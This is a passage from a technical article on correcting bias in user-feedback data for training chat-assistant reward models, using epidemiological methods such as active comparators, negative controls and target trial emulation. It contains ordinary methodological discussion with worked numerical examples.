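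Search engines face a similar ambiguity, since people may click a result because it is relevant or because it is near the top. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse models that predict the probability of a click from the sum of a position score and a relevance score. If each document always appears in the same position, raising a position's score and lowering the relevance scores of its documents by the same amount leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. They prove that the scores can be separated, up to a constant, if enough documents appear in more than one position to link all the positions together. Similar documents in different positions can also separate the scores, at least approximately.

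This works because position affects clicks without affecting relevance. ImplicitRM has no such variable, since both of its networks take the same text as input. A developer could add the user's device, because copying is harder on a phone. If the same answers appeared on phones and laptops, the developer could estimate from the log how much the device affects copying. But the developer couldn't tell whether people copy code more often than conversation because they like it more or because they have a use for it elsewhere. To find that out, the developer needs a direct measure of satisfaction or an assumption about how people behave.

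### Adding knowledge of response rates

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (May 2026), from Cisco, admits this ambiguity openly. Its method estimates what share of a system's answers are satisfactory, topic by topic, and does not train a reward model. It uses both thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which provide one more observation than copies do but also add an unknown. Let q be the share of satisfactory answers, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user leaves feedback, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Then

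thumbs-up per interaction = q × r₊

thumbs-down per interaction = (1 − q) × r₋

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates give two equations, but there are three unknowns, which are the share of answers that are satisfactory and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave feedback. Suppose 3% of interactions get a thumbs-up and 4% get a thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave feedback, 43% of the answers are satisfactory. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to leave it (10% against 5%), the figure is 60%. If satisfied users are more likely to leave it (10% against 5.7%), the figure is 30%. More feedback would make the 3% and 4% more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these cases.

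The Cisco method chooses between such cases with Bayesian priors, which are assumptions about likely values that the data can revise. One prior puts r₊ at around 7%, and probably between 4% and 11%. Another puts dissatisfied users' response rate at about 2.5 times that of satisfied users, with a probable range of 1.4 to 4.6. The method makes no strong assumption about q.

To test this, the researchers simulated user feedback on 20,000 UltraFeedback responses, 62.5% of which counted as satisfactory by GPT-4's scores. They grouped the prompts into topics and discarded about half of the responses because they fitted no topic. In each topic, dissatisfied users were more likely to give feedback than satisfied ones by a random factor between 1 and a set maximum. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points.

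| Maximum factor | 1 (no difference) | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-up in the raw feedback | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Same Bayesian model, weak priors | 10.9 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 35.9 |
| Informed priors | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

With informed priors, the error ranged from 4.4 to 12.9 points, a large improvement whenever dissatisfied users responded more often than satisfied ones. When both groups responded equally often, the correction made the estimate worse because it adjusted for a difference that did not exist.

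The informed priors were also close to the truth in the simulation. The researchers drew satisfied users' response rates from a range of 2% to 12%, which averages 7%, the same as the centre of the prior. When the maximum factor was 10, a typical factor was about 3, compared with 2.5 in the prior. The results show what the method can do when a developer's assumptions are roughly right, but the researchers did not test assumptions that were badly wrong.

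Even with good priors, the estimate is imprecise. In 50 repeated simulations, the 95% interval contained the true value every time, but it was typically about 40 points wide. An interval that wide doesn't help much in deciding whether a new version is better than the last.

A model can fit the feedback well even when its assumptions are wrong. A version that assumed equal response rates within each topic predicted the feedback counts about as well as one with informed priors, but its estimate of true quality was off by 26 points, while the other's was off by 8.

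Developers need a source for the priors, and the Cisco paper suggests taking them from a dashboard. It sets r₊ to twice the thumbs-up rate, and the ratio of r₋ to r₊ to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. Both rules assume that half of all answers are satisfactory, so they always give q as 50%. With 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down, r₊ is 10% and q is 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%. With the two rates reversed, r₊ is 20% and q is 0.10 / 0.20, again 50%.

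The paper advises developers to set the priors once and keep them for later versions. Changes in the counts could then indicate whether quality has risen or fallen, as long as the new version doesn't change how readily people react. To estimate the level of quality, a developer could use a small sample of interactions that people have rated directly, which the paper recommends as a check.

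## What is confounding by indication, and where does it occur in feedback data?

Ratings could mislead even if every user rated every answer, because a system may choose an answer for a reason that also predicts how the user will rate it. The same problem occurs in medicine when doctors prescribe a drug for a condition that also affects the patient's outcome. The medical reason for a treatment is called its indication, so this bias is called confounding by indication. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* covers 117 articles on drug studies, and 38 of them mention confounding by indication, more than mention any other type of confounding.

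### Sick patients and healthy users

*Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a Finnish study of blood pressure drugs. In a preliminary analysis, men who took diuretics died of prostate cancer at 2.6 times the rate of men who did not. The ratio was highest, at 3.2, among men who had taken a low dose for a year or less. A drug that caused deaths would normally do more harm at higher doses and over longer periods, so this pattern suggested a bias.

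The excess came mainly from two diuretics, furosemide and spironolactone, which doctors often prescribe for fluid retention in the last stage of cancer. The men were taking the drugs because they were already dying. Excluding these two drugs lowered the ratio to 1.25 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.49). The remaining 25% excess could be a real effect or leftover bias.

The healthy-user effect works in the opposite direction, making a treatment look good because healthier or more careful people take it. In *Statin Adherence and Risk of Accidents*, Dormuth, Patrick and colleagues (2009) studied patients in British Columbia who took cholesterol-lowering statins. Those who kept taking them had a 25% lower rate of car accidents and a 23% lower rate of workplace accidents. Statins don't plausibly prevent car crashes, so the patients must have differed in other ways.

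Studies of influenza vaccine in older people show how large this effect can be. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 or older over an eight-year period. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, so a value below 1 looks like protection.

| | Before flu season | During flu season | After flu season |
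|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people's survival advantage was greatest before flu season, when the vaccine had no flu deaths to prevent. The researchers concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get the vaccine, and that this bias was large enough to explain all of the apparent protection during the season. The comparison therefore could not show whether the vaccine saved lives.

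Adjusting for patients' recorded diagnoses made the problem worse, moving the ratio for deaths during the flu season from 0.56 to 0.51, further from no effect. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015) offer an explanation in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a review of 23 such studies. Doctors encourage people with chronic diseases to get vaccinated, which makes the vaccine look less effective. But a small group of very frail people may go without it, which makes it look more effective. Diagnosis codes capture the diseases but not the frailty, so adjusting for them removes only the first bias, which had been offsetting the second.

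Better data on frailty can reduce this bias. In a 2008 study reported by MDedge, a medical news outlet, the vaccine seemed to reduce the risk of pneumonia by 40% before the flu season. The effect almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for frailty and illness. But in a Canadian study that Remschmidt and colleagues discuss, adding measures of how well people functioned in daily life reduced the healthy-user effect without eliminating it.

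### Reasons for showing an answer

Suppose an assistant's router sends 90% of hard prompts and 10% of easy ones to its stronger version and the rest to its weaker one, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. Users approve of 65% of the stronger version's answers to hard prompts and 95% of its answers to easy ones. For the weaker version, the figures are 50% and 90%. The stronger version does better on both kinds of prompt, but its overall approval rate in the log is 68%, compared with 86% for the weaker version, because it gets most of the hard prompts.

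A reward model that receives the prompt can in principle adjust for the prompt's difficulty. The adjustment will be wrong if the model estimates difficulty poorly, or if the router used information the model never receives, such as the user's failed attempts in an earlier chat. The model may then attribute the low ratings to the stronger version's style.

Second answers have a similar problem. Users usually ask for another answer because they disliked the first, so they may already be annoyed or have an unusually difficult question. If the system makes second answers longer, length will be associated with poor ratings. A developer who instead counts each second answer as preferred to the first makes the opposite error. The comparison includes only first answers that failed, so second answers will tend to look better even if they are no better on average.

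Filtering by an earlier reward model can produce something closer to the healthy-user effect. Suppose half of the short answers and half of the long ones are accurate, and the old reward model favours length. It passes every long answer but only the accurate short ones, so raters see short answers that are all accurate and long answers that are accurate half the time. A new reward model trained on their ratings will learn to favour short answers if it can't recognise accuracy, reversing the old model's bias. Early access to a new version creates a healthy-user effect among the raters themselves, since the keenest users tend to sign up first and may rate any version generously.

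A rule meant to select hard prompts can select long conversations instead. Nie and colleagues at Meta wanted prompts that their chatbot handled badly, to use in reinforcement learning. A common way to find such prompts is to take the ones whose responses have the lowest average reward. In Meta's data, this over-represented role-play and romantic chats fourfold, because long conversations received systematically lower scores.

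This can happen because, under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. It changes the prompt's average score but not the variance of its scores, so Meta switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score. Meta also uses reward scores to monitor the difficulty of prompts in the conversations it sends to annotators, so a poor measure of difficulty could affect which answers people rate as well as which prompts the policy trains on.

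To create fine-tuning examples, Meta picks the most suitable model for each prompt (routing) and keeps only a top-scoring response that passes a threshold (filtering). Nobody has to rate these responses, but if a developer sent responses chosen this way to raters, both steps could bias the ratings.

Epidemiologists have three remedies for confounding by indication that could be adapted to check feedback data. The checks below are proposals, and the evidence for the remedies comes from medicine.

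### Comparing treatments given for the same reason

The first remedy is to compare treated patients with patients who received a different treatment for the same condition, instead of with untreated patients. Epidemiologists call the second treatment an active comparator. If doctors prescribe both treatments to similar patients, the condition affects both groups equally and largely cancels out of the comparison.

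*Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* describes a study of heart attacks among people taking proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The study compared periods on and off the drug in the same patient, which removes confounding by fixed traits such as sex, but not by a reason for treatment that comes and goes, such as chest pain mistaken for heartburn. The researchers therefore made the same comparison for H2 blockers, which also reduce stomach acid, and divided one relative risk by the other. If heart attacks were 1.5 times as common during treatment with either drug, for example, the ratio would be 1. After this correction, the apparent link between proton pump inhibitors and heart attacks disappeared.

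A developer could compare two strong versions that received hard prompts under the same routing rule, rather than a strong version with a weak one. The developer could also compare second answers only with other second answers, and filtered answers only with answers that passed the same filter. If a feature such as length seems harmful across the whole log but not within these groups, the reason for showing the answer probably explains much of the difference.

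Pairwise comparisons remove more of the confounding, because both answers share the same prompt and user. But they don't correct for filtering, which can still make the short answers in the pairs unusually good.

The comparison fails if the two groups only seem alike. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) warns that doctors may prefer a new drug for sicker or healthier patients even when an older drug has the same official use. Likewise, even among hard prompts, a router may send the hardest to its newest model.

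### Starting with new users

A study that begins with current users of a drug will miss early harm, because patients who reacted badly have stopped taking it or died. The drug may also have already affected the current users' health measurements, and adjusting for those measurements can remove part of its effect from the estimate.

A new-user design avoids both problems. The analyst selects people who have not taken the drug for a set period, such as 12 months, then records their health before the first dose and follows them from that dose. Some researchers recommend combining this with an active comparator, in which case participants must not have taken either drug recently. The main drawback is a smaller sample.

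Chat assistants lose dissatisfied users too. Suppose 1,000 people try a new version and 400 dislike it. If half of those 400 leave after a week, approval among the remaining users rises from 60% to 75% (600 of 800), although nobody has changed their mind. A developer who compares approval among established users of an old version with approval among everyone trying a new one will underrate the new one.

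Analysts can check for this by repeating the analysis using only each person's first rated answer from either version, with the user's characteristics recorded beforehand. A large change in the result would suggest that user departures or earlier exchanges had influenced the ratings. A similar check within conversations uses only the first reply, before the model could affect the user's mood or the style of the chat.

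These restrictions discard a lot of data. Meta requires at least 10% of its curated samples to be first turns of conversations. At that minimum, a check restricted to first turns would drop 90% of the sample. It would also miss problems that appear only in long chats, such as repetition. First impressions may also be unusual, since people may like a new version simply because it is new.

Few users of an established assistant are new to it. In medicine, the prevalent new-user design compares people who switch to a new drug with people who stay on the old one. A developer could similarly compare people who moved to the new version with people who had used the old version for just as long and stayed with it. But the two groups may still differ if users chose whether to switch.

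When Meta tested new models before release, it showed annotators a response from each of the old and new models at every turn and asked which they preferred. It then continued the conversation with one of the two responses picked at random, regardless of the annotator's preference, so that earlier turns would not favour either model.

### Outcomes the answer cannot affect

Dormuth and colleagues used car accidents as a negative control outcome. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set two conditions for such an outcome: the treatment must not cause it, and it must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Accidents are useful in studies of statins because careful people probably have fewer accidents and also look after their health in other ways. Eye colour would meet the first condition but couldn't be used to detect differences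 in carefulness.

The analyst states which bias they suspect and in which direction they expect it to shift the result, then repeats the main analysis with the negative control in place of the real outcome. An association suggests that the groups already differed. The analyst should decide beforehand how small an association must be to count as none.

For feedback data, the simplest negative control is something that happened before the answer appeared. Suppose a developer wants to know whether emojis raise approval. The user's previous message was cheerful for 60% of answers with an emoji and 45% of answers without one. The answer can't have changed a message the user had already sent, so the two groups differed from the start. At least part of any difference in approval may come from the user's mood.

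The check is uninformative if the analyst has already adjusted for the mood of that message, because it always passes when the messages being compared have the same mood. A better control is something the reward model never receives, such as the share of answers the user approved of in the previous week. If emojis still predict that share after the analyst has adjusted for the whole conversation, the users differ in a way that the reward model's input doesn't capture.

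Negative controls can also replace the treatment. Two model versions sometimes give identical answers, such as a standard refusal. When these answers are first replies to similar prompts, users who don't know which version they are using should rate them equally. If the ratings differ, the versions are probably serving different kinds of users.

The dispute over the vaccine studies shows how such checks can go wrong. Nine of the 23 studies that Remschmidt and colleagues reviewed still found a statistically significant effect outside the flu season after adjustment. Some researchers objected that the vaccine could have a real effect in those months, because the virus may circulate just before and after the season and flu can cause deaths months after an infection. However, a Canadian team that used quasi-random variation in who got vaccinated found no effect outside the season, which supports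 the explanation that the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups differed. A similar problem can arise in feedback data, because users can rate an earlier answer after reading a later one. An analyst should therefore run the check using only ratings whose timestamps precede the answer under study.

Passing a negative control test can also be misleading, because the sample may be too small to show a difference or two biases may cancel out, as confounding by indication and the healthy-user effect partly did in the vaccine data. A failure doesn't always mean that there is a confounder, since *Negative controls* points out that measurement error or selection can also produce an association. In a review of 184 papers cited by Bots and colleagues, only 4.3% explained why the negative control should share the biases of the main comparison.

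With dozens of negative controls, an analyst can estimate how large the bias typically is. One method fits a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation τ, to the apparent effects on outcomes that the treatment can't affect. It then tests the main estimate, which has standard error s, against that distribution instead of against zero:

z = (estimate − μ) / √(τ² + s²)

Suppose emojis seem to raise approval by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1. The usual test gives z = 6, which is very strong evidence of an effect. Now suppose emojis also seem to raise 40 earlier outcomes, which they can't have affected, such as the share of cheerful messages. If these apparent effects average 3 points with a standard deviation of 2, correcting for the bias gives z = (6 − 3) / √(1² + 2²) ≈ 1.3, which is weak evidence. The correction assumes that the 40 outcomes represent the bias in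 the main comparison, which no test can confirm. It also makes real effects easier to miss.

### When the reason is a line of code

Adjusting for a doctor's reasons for choosing a treatment works only if the data include those reasons, as Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) stress in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*. Doctors often act on things they don't write down, such as how frail a patient looks.

A routing or filtering rule is code, so a developer can log its inputs, the score it calculated, the threshold, the chosen version and the candidates it rejected. The developer could then adjust for the actual reason an answer appeared, whereas epidemiologists often have to rely on incomplete substitutes such as diagnosis codes. Developers have this advantage only if they keep the log, because they can't always reconstruct an old router's decisions after replacing it.

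When a router follows a fixed rule, the developer knows the reason for every decision, but there may be no overlap between the prompts each version answers. For example, if the router sends every prompt with a difficulty score above 0.7 to the stronger version, the log contains no answers from the weaker version to those prompts. Medical data often has overlap because doctors disagree and give similar patients different drugs.

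Some of the reasons are known only to the user. A log can show that someone asked for a second answer, picked a version from a menu or signed up for early access, but it usually doesn't show why. For those decisions, the developer has the same difficulty as a researcher working from a doctor's prescriptions.

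## What randomised experiment should the data imitate?

Active comparators, new-user designs and negative controls each deal with one weakness in observational data, whereas target trial emulation deals with the design of the whole study. The analyst writes the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, called the target trial, then analyses existing data to match it as closely as possible. *Are Target Trial Emulations (TTEs) the “gold standard” for observational studies?* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2023) traces the idea back to at least 1953, when a researcher named Dorn advised colleagues to ask how they would do a study if they could do it as an experiment. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) sets out the modern version and lists what the protocol must contain.

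### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Between 1982 and 1992, US prescriptions of hormone therapy for menopause more than doubled, partly because the hormones seemed to prevent heart disease. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies in which women who took combined estrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease. But in 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to these hormones or a placebo, reported that the hormone group had 1.29 times the placebo group's risk (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63).

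In *Target Trial Emulation*, a Harvard lecture, Mittleman (2026) argues that confounding, such as the healthy-user effect, probably did not cause the conflict. One analysis of the Nurses' Health Study, which has followed a large group of women by questionnaire, adjusted for more than 20 characteristics, from smoking to the husband's education. The hazard ratio was still 0.68, meaning that hormone users developed heart disease at 0.68 times the rate of non-users.

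The analysis had compared women who were already taking hormones with women who never took them. Some of the current users had started years earlier, so the analysis could miss early harm, the problem that new-user designs avoid. The never-users were also a flawed comparison group, because the analysts could identify them only by looking ahead to later questionnaires. Hernán and Robins point out that no randomised trial could compare current users with never-users, even in principle.

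### Writing the protocol

A protocol starts with the *eligibility criteria*. Mittleman's target trial for this question admits postmenopausal women who have no history of heart disease and have not used hormones for two years. The criteria can depend only on what is known on the day a woman enters. A trial cannot restrict entry to women who will still be answering questionnaires in five years, so the emulation can't either.

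The *treatment strategies* are to start estrogen plus progestin or not to start hormone therapy. A woman who starts estrogen alone follows neither strategy, so the analyst leaves her out. The strategies must exist in ordinary practice, which rules out a placebo.

*Assignment* is random in the target trial. In the data, women and their doctors chose the treatment, and *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* describes this as the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its emulation. The analyst adjusts for age, smoking, cholesterol and other confounders, and assumes that the choice was as good as random among women who are alike in these respects.

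*Time zero* is when the analyst decides whether a woman is eligible, assigns her to a strategy and starts *follow-up*. Follow-up ends when she develops heart disease, dies, leaves the study or reaches a fixed date. The *outcome* is doctor-confirmed heart disease. Doctors know which drugs their patients take, so they may look harder for disease in some patients than in others, which a blinded trial would prevent.

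The *causal contrast* is the effect the analyst wants to estimate. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whether or not the woman keeps to it. Its closest equivalent in observational data is the effect of starting treatment. The per-protocol effect is the effect of following the strategy throughout. The *analysis plan* is the method for estimating each effect, including which confounders to adjust for.

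*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study in this way, comparing women who had just started hormones with eligible women who had not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 in the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). The apparent protection disappeared, but both intervals include 1, so the reanalysis alone would not have established harm. Mittleman's slides put the 1.42 beside a trial result of 1.24 without mentioning that the 1.42 covers only the first two years, which makes the agreement look simpler than it was. Hernán and colleagues attribute the remaining difference from the trial mostly to length of follow-up and time since menopause.

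Pearce and Vandenbroucke note that more conventional analyses produced very similar findings once they were adjusted for time since first use. The improvement therefore came from accounting for when treatment began. A protocol forces the analyst to do this, but other methods can do it too.

### A protocol for brief and detailed answers

Suppose a developer has only old logs and wants to know whether users would approve more of a brief answer than a detailed one to the same prompt. The protocol proposed in the table adapts the medical format to feedback data. It assumes that the assistant displays each answer all at once.

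| Part | Target trial | Emulation from old logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | First prompts in a new chat that ask for information, from users with at least a month of history | The same, judged only on what the log recorded before the answer appeared |
| Strategies | Show an answer of at most 100 words, or one of 250 to 500 words, from the same model version | The same; answers of other lengths drop out |
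| Assignment | A random draw for each prompt | Assume that length was as good as random among prompts with the same topic, difficulty, user history, device, routing decision and date |
| Time zero | The moment the answer appears on the screen | The same |
| Follow-up | 24 hours, whether or not the chat continues | The same |
| Outcome | The user's yes or no when asked whether the answer was good | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on that answer; silence counts as missing, not as disapproval |
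| Causal contrast | Approval if every eligible prompt got a brief answer, minus approval if every one got a detailed answer | The same |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as randomised, allowing for users who appear more than once | Also adjust for the characteristics listed under assignment, allow for missing ratings, and run a negative control |

The contrast is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of giving someone a detailed answer even if they read only the first paragraph. Developers usually want this effect because the next model's users will skim too. Estimating a per-protocol effect would require knowing what each person read.

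The strategies need the most thought. Mittleman warns about studies that compare people with a body mass index above and below 25, because people can get below 25 in many ways and no trial could assign the number itself. Answer length has the same problem, since some answers in the logs are short because the question was simple and others because the model knew little. In the target trial, the developer would tell the model how long to make each answer. If the old system sometimes gave the model a length instruction, the developer should compare answers written under different instructions.

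The outcome is the weakest part of the emulation. Suppose 1% of eligible answers get a rating, and 60% of those ratings are thumbs-up. True approval could then be anywhere from 0.6%, if everyone who gave no rating disapproved, to 99.6%, if they all approved. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the users who gave no rating.

The developer could instead choose an outcome that the log records for every answer, such as whether it got a thumbs-up within 24 hours. In a medical parallel from Hernán and Robins, doctors may look harder for breast cancer in women who take hormones. This biases a study of how often the disease occurs, but not a study of how many women have breast surgery, because surgery that results from the extra attention is part of what the second study is meant to count. An emulation that counts thumbs-up clicks has no missing outcomes, but it measures what makes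 people click, which can differ from what serves them well, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests.

Many assistants display an answer word by word, so the first word doesn't show which strategy the answer will follow. If a user stops a detailed answer after 80 words because it is wrong, and the analyst classifies answers by the text on the screen, the failure counts against brief answers. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same difficulty in a comparison of lung cancer patients who had surgery within six months with patients who had none. If the analyst waits to see who has surgery, patients who die before they can have it are counted as deaths in the group without surgery.

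One solution is to put a copy of each record in each group. The analyst then drops a copy when the record stops fitting that group's strategy. The brief copy would be dropped when the answer passes 100 words, and the detailed copy if the model finishes before 250. A user who gives up at word 80 then counts in both groups, which is fair because the answer could still have turned out brief or detailed. Since copies are not dropped at random, the analyst has to reweight those that remain.

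### Using the future to choose the data

*Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) describes the errors that arise when eligibility, treatment and time zero do not line up. These errors would bias a study even if it had measured every confounder. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias of this kind. Several common ways of preparing feedback data cause the same misalignment.

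Keeping only rated answers selects users by whether they gave a rating, which happens after time zero. Hansford and colleagues describe the same flaw in a study of knee replacements, which included only patients who supplied follow-up data 12 months after surgery. The protocol keeps users who gave no rating and treats their outcomes as missing, so the analyst has to state how they might differ from users who did.

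Keeping only chats that continued can similarly bias the comparison, even when users are assigned at random. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen users get a brief first answer and another 1,000 get a detailed one. In each group, 600 users like the answer, and half of them send another message. Of the 400 who dislike it, 300 write again after a brief answer, to ask for more, but only 100 do after a detailed one. Among chats that continue, 50% of users liked the brief answer (300 of 600) and 75% liked the detailed one (300 of 400), although the two styles were equally popular among all users.

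Developers may also credit an answer with a thumbs-up left at the end of the chat, which only users who stay that long can give. Suppose instead that 300 of the 600 satisfied users leave at once after a detailed answer, because they have what they need, while 100 do so after a brief one. If a tenth of those who stay leave a thumbs-up, brief answers get 50 and detailed ones get 30. The protocol avoids this by counting only reactions to the answer itself and giving both groups the same 24 hours. Ending follow-up at the user's next message would not work, because that message may come sooner after a brief answer.

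The easiest error to miss is classifying a chat by what happened later in it. Suppose 500 chats get detailed answers throughout, 500 get brief ones, and style makes no difference. In each group, 200 users leave unhappy after the first answer. The other 300 stay for at least three answers, and half of them give a thumbs-up, so the true rate is 30% for both styles. An analyst who counts a chat as detailed only if it contains at least three detailed answers will find a rate of 50% for detailed chats (150 of 300) and 21% for all others (150 of 700), because the 200 unhappy users who left after one detailed answer are counted in the comparison group.

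Epidemiologists call the time before the third answer immortal time, because nobody in the detailed group could have left during it. It can distort results greatly. Hansford and colleagues report a study of chemotherapy for colon cancer in which shorter treatment seemed to multiply the death rate by 3.33. The analysis had grouped patients by how much treatment they completed, so patients who died early were likely to be counted as having had a short course. When the researchers used the copying method instead, the hazard ratio was 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial, although the interval was wide (0.43 to 2.14).

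### A new trial at every turn

The protocol for brief and detailed answers uses only the first prompt of each chat, which discards most of the data. Medical studies have the same problem when people are eligible more than once. Hernán and colleagues, in their paper on "self-inflicted injuries" in observational analyses, give the example of a woman who first qualifies for a hormone study at 52 and develops breast cancer at 62. She was eligible in each of the 120 months in between.

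An analyst can pick one of those months as time zero or emulate a sequence of trials, one starting every month. Each trial compares women who start hormones that month with eligible women who do not. A woman who starts in month 36 is in the comparison group for the 35 earlier trials and ineligible for the later ones. Pooling the trials gives a more precise estimate than using one month per woman, but the analyst has to account for the same women appearing in many trials when calculating the margin of error.

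Hansford and colleagues show how this design corrected a finding about statins and cancer. An earlier study had found that the odds of lung cancer among people who took statins for more than four years were 0.23 times the odds among people who took none. That study included people already taking the drug and classified patients by how long they eventually took it. A sequence of emulated trials that compared people who started statins with people who did not gave a hazard ratio of 1.02 for cancer (0.99 to 1.05), consistent with randomised trials.

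In feedback data, each turn of a chat could be treated as the start of a separate trial. For the fifth turn, the analyst would take every chat that reached it and compare brief with detailed fifth answers, adjusting for everything up to the user's fifth message, including the user's mood and the length of earlier answers. Including only chats that reached the fifth turn doesn't bias this trial, because they reached it before the fifth answer appeared. It would bias a trial of first answers, because those can affect whether a chat lasts that long. The fifth-turn result applies only to chats that reach that turn. An average pooled across turns counts a 20-turn chat up to 20 times, so the developer should also report the effect at each turn.

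Hernán and Robins suggest emulating the reverse trial as a check, which suits this design. If starting a drug and stopping it both seem to lower a risk, at least one of the comparisons is probably unfair. A developer could look separately at chats in which the previous answer was detailed and chats in which it was brief. If a change of style seems to raise approval in both groups, it is more likely that users approve because the model changed style at their request than because they like variety. The analyst should then adjust for the request.

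If the developer moves users to a new version gradually, the launch could also be treated as a sequence of trials, with one starting each day. The analyst would compare the users who move that day with those still on the old version, and follow both groups for two weeks. If 5% of all users move each day, most of the comparison group will be on the new version before the two weeks are over, and the intention-to-treat effect will understate the difference between the versions. Hernán and colleagues had this problem with women who later started or stopped hormones, and adjusting for it raised the hazard ratio for the first two years from 1.42 to 1.61. For a launch, the analyst could stop following each waiting user on the day they move, then correct for any differences between those who move early and late. If everyone moves on the same day, there is no comparison group, and the date becomes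 a confounder.

### Agreement with real trials

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested the method by emulating 30 completed and two ongoing trials with US insurance claims, registering every protocol in advance. Yang and colleagues report in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* that the emulated and randomised results had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for trials that the claims data could emulate closely and 0.53 for the rest.

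The gap between 0.93 and 0.53 suggests that success depends on whether the data contain what the protocol needs. But the researchers made this split after the main analysis, and each half had only 16 trials. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.53 in a sample of 16 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.8.

A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern with weaker agreement across 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between the paired estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest emulations. In 79% of pairs, the two estimates differed by no more than chance could explain. On average, the emulations did not consistently overestimate or underestimate effects, although those based on insurance claims tended to underestimate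 them.

These figures may overstate how well the method works. Wang and colleagues note that all of these emulations were done after the trial results were published, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol or registration. Analysts who already know the trial's result can, even unintentionally, make choices that reproduce it.

The results also come almost entirely from drugs, so we can't use them to predict how well an emulation would work on feedback data. A comparison of brief and detailed answers would do well on one of the review's criteria, since both groups get a real treatment. It would do poorly on the outcome, because the reviewers gave lower marks to outcomes with many missing values or only weak proxies. Agreement was also worse when treatments took time to work. Answers can have delayed effects too, as when a user acts on one and finds weeks later that it was wrong,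 and a 24-hour window misses these. However, many developers have run A/B tests, so they could emulate an old test from the logs of users outside it and see whether the two results agree.

### What the protocol leaves unsolved

Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues (2024) warn in *“Target Trial Emulation” for Observational Studies* that the method is "not a panacea". They discuss a well-aligned study of two Covid-19 vaccines among US veterans. It matched people on characteristics such as age, sex, race and whether they lived in a city, but not on occupation, which may also affect the risk of infection. Hubbard and colleagues add that health records have gaps and errors that a protocol cannot fix, and that researchers seldom register observational studies in advance.

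Pearce and Vandenbroucke describe an emulation that found that statins reduced deaths, as trials had shown, but also that blood pressure drugs increased them, contrary to many trials. They conclude that confounding is sometimes intractable, and that a formal protocol may then make a study seem more rigorous than it is. In such cases they would rather use other designs, or compare several studies whose biases should run in opposite directions. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because it implies a closer likeness to a trial than observational data can achieve.

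Defenders reply that the method is mainly meant to clarify the question, not to control confounding, and that it doesn't tie researchers to a single study or rule out other designs. Hansford and colleagues, who recommend the method, also say that it doesn't remove confounding or measurement error. The two sides agree on these limits and differ mainly over whether every causal question should start from an imagined trial.

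In the earlier example of experts and novices, the log omitted the user profiles that the old model had read, so even an emulation with a perfect time zero would wrongly favour detailed answers. But to fill in the assignment row, the developer would have to list everything that influenced the length of an answer, and would find that the profile was missing. Hernán and Robins make a related point about medical databases, where writing a target trial helps researchers argue for recording the items they lack.

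Readers can check an emulation only if its protocol is public. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 200 emulations in which only 58% fully described theirs. *Transparent reporting of observational studies emulating a target trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) introduced TARGET, a 21-item checklist, to address such problems. Researchers who follow it identify the study as observational, specify the target trial, explain how they matched each part to the data, and report how far the estimates depend on their assumptions. The checklist covers trials that assign each individual to one group and emulations that adjust for confounders at baseline. It would suit the protocol for first answers, but a policy of giving brief answers throughout a chat would need more than the checklist covers, because each answer affects the user's next message and therefore the confounders at the next turn.

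Yang and colleagues would treat an emulation only as supporting evidence when a randomised trial is feasible and ethical. A developer can usually randomise the length of a live assistant's answers. Old logs are more useful for questions that no new experiment can answer, such as how people reacted to a retired version.

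## Can old feedback be reweighted to fit a new model?

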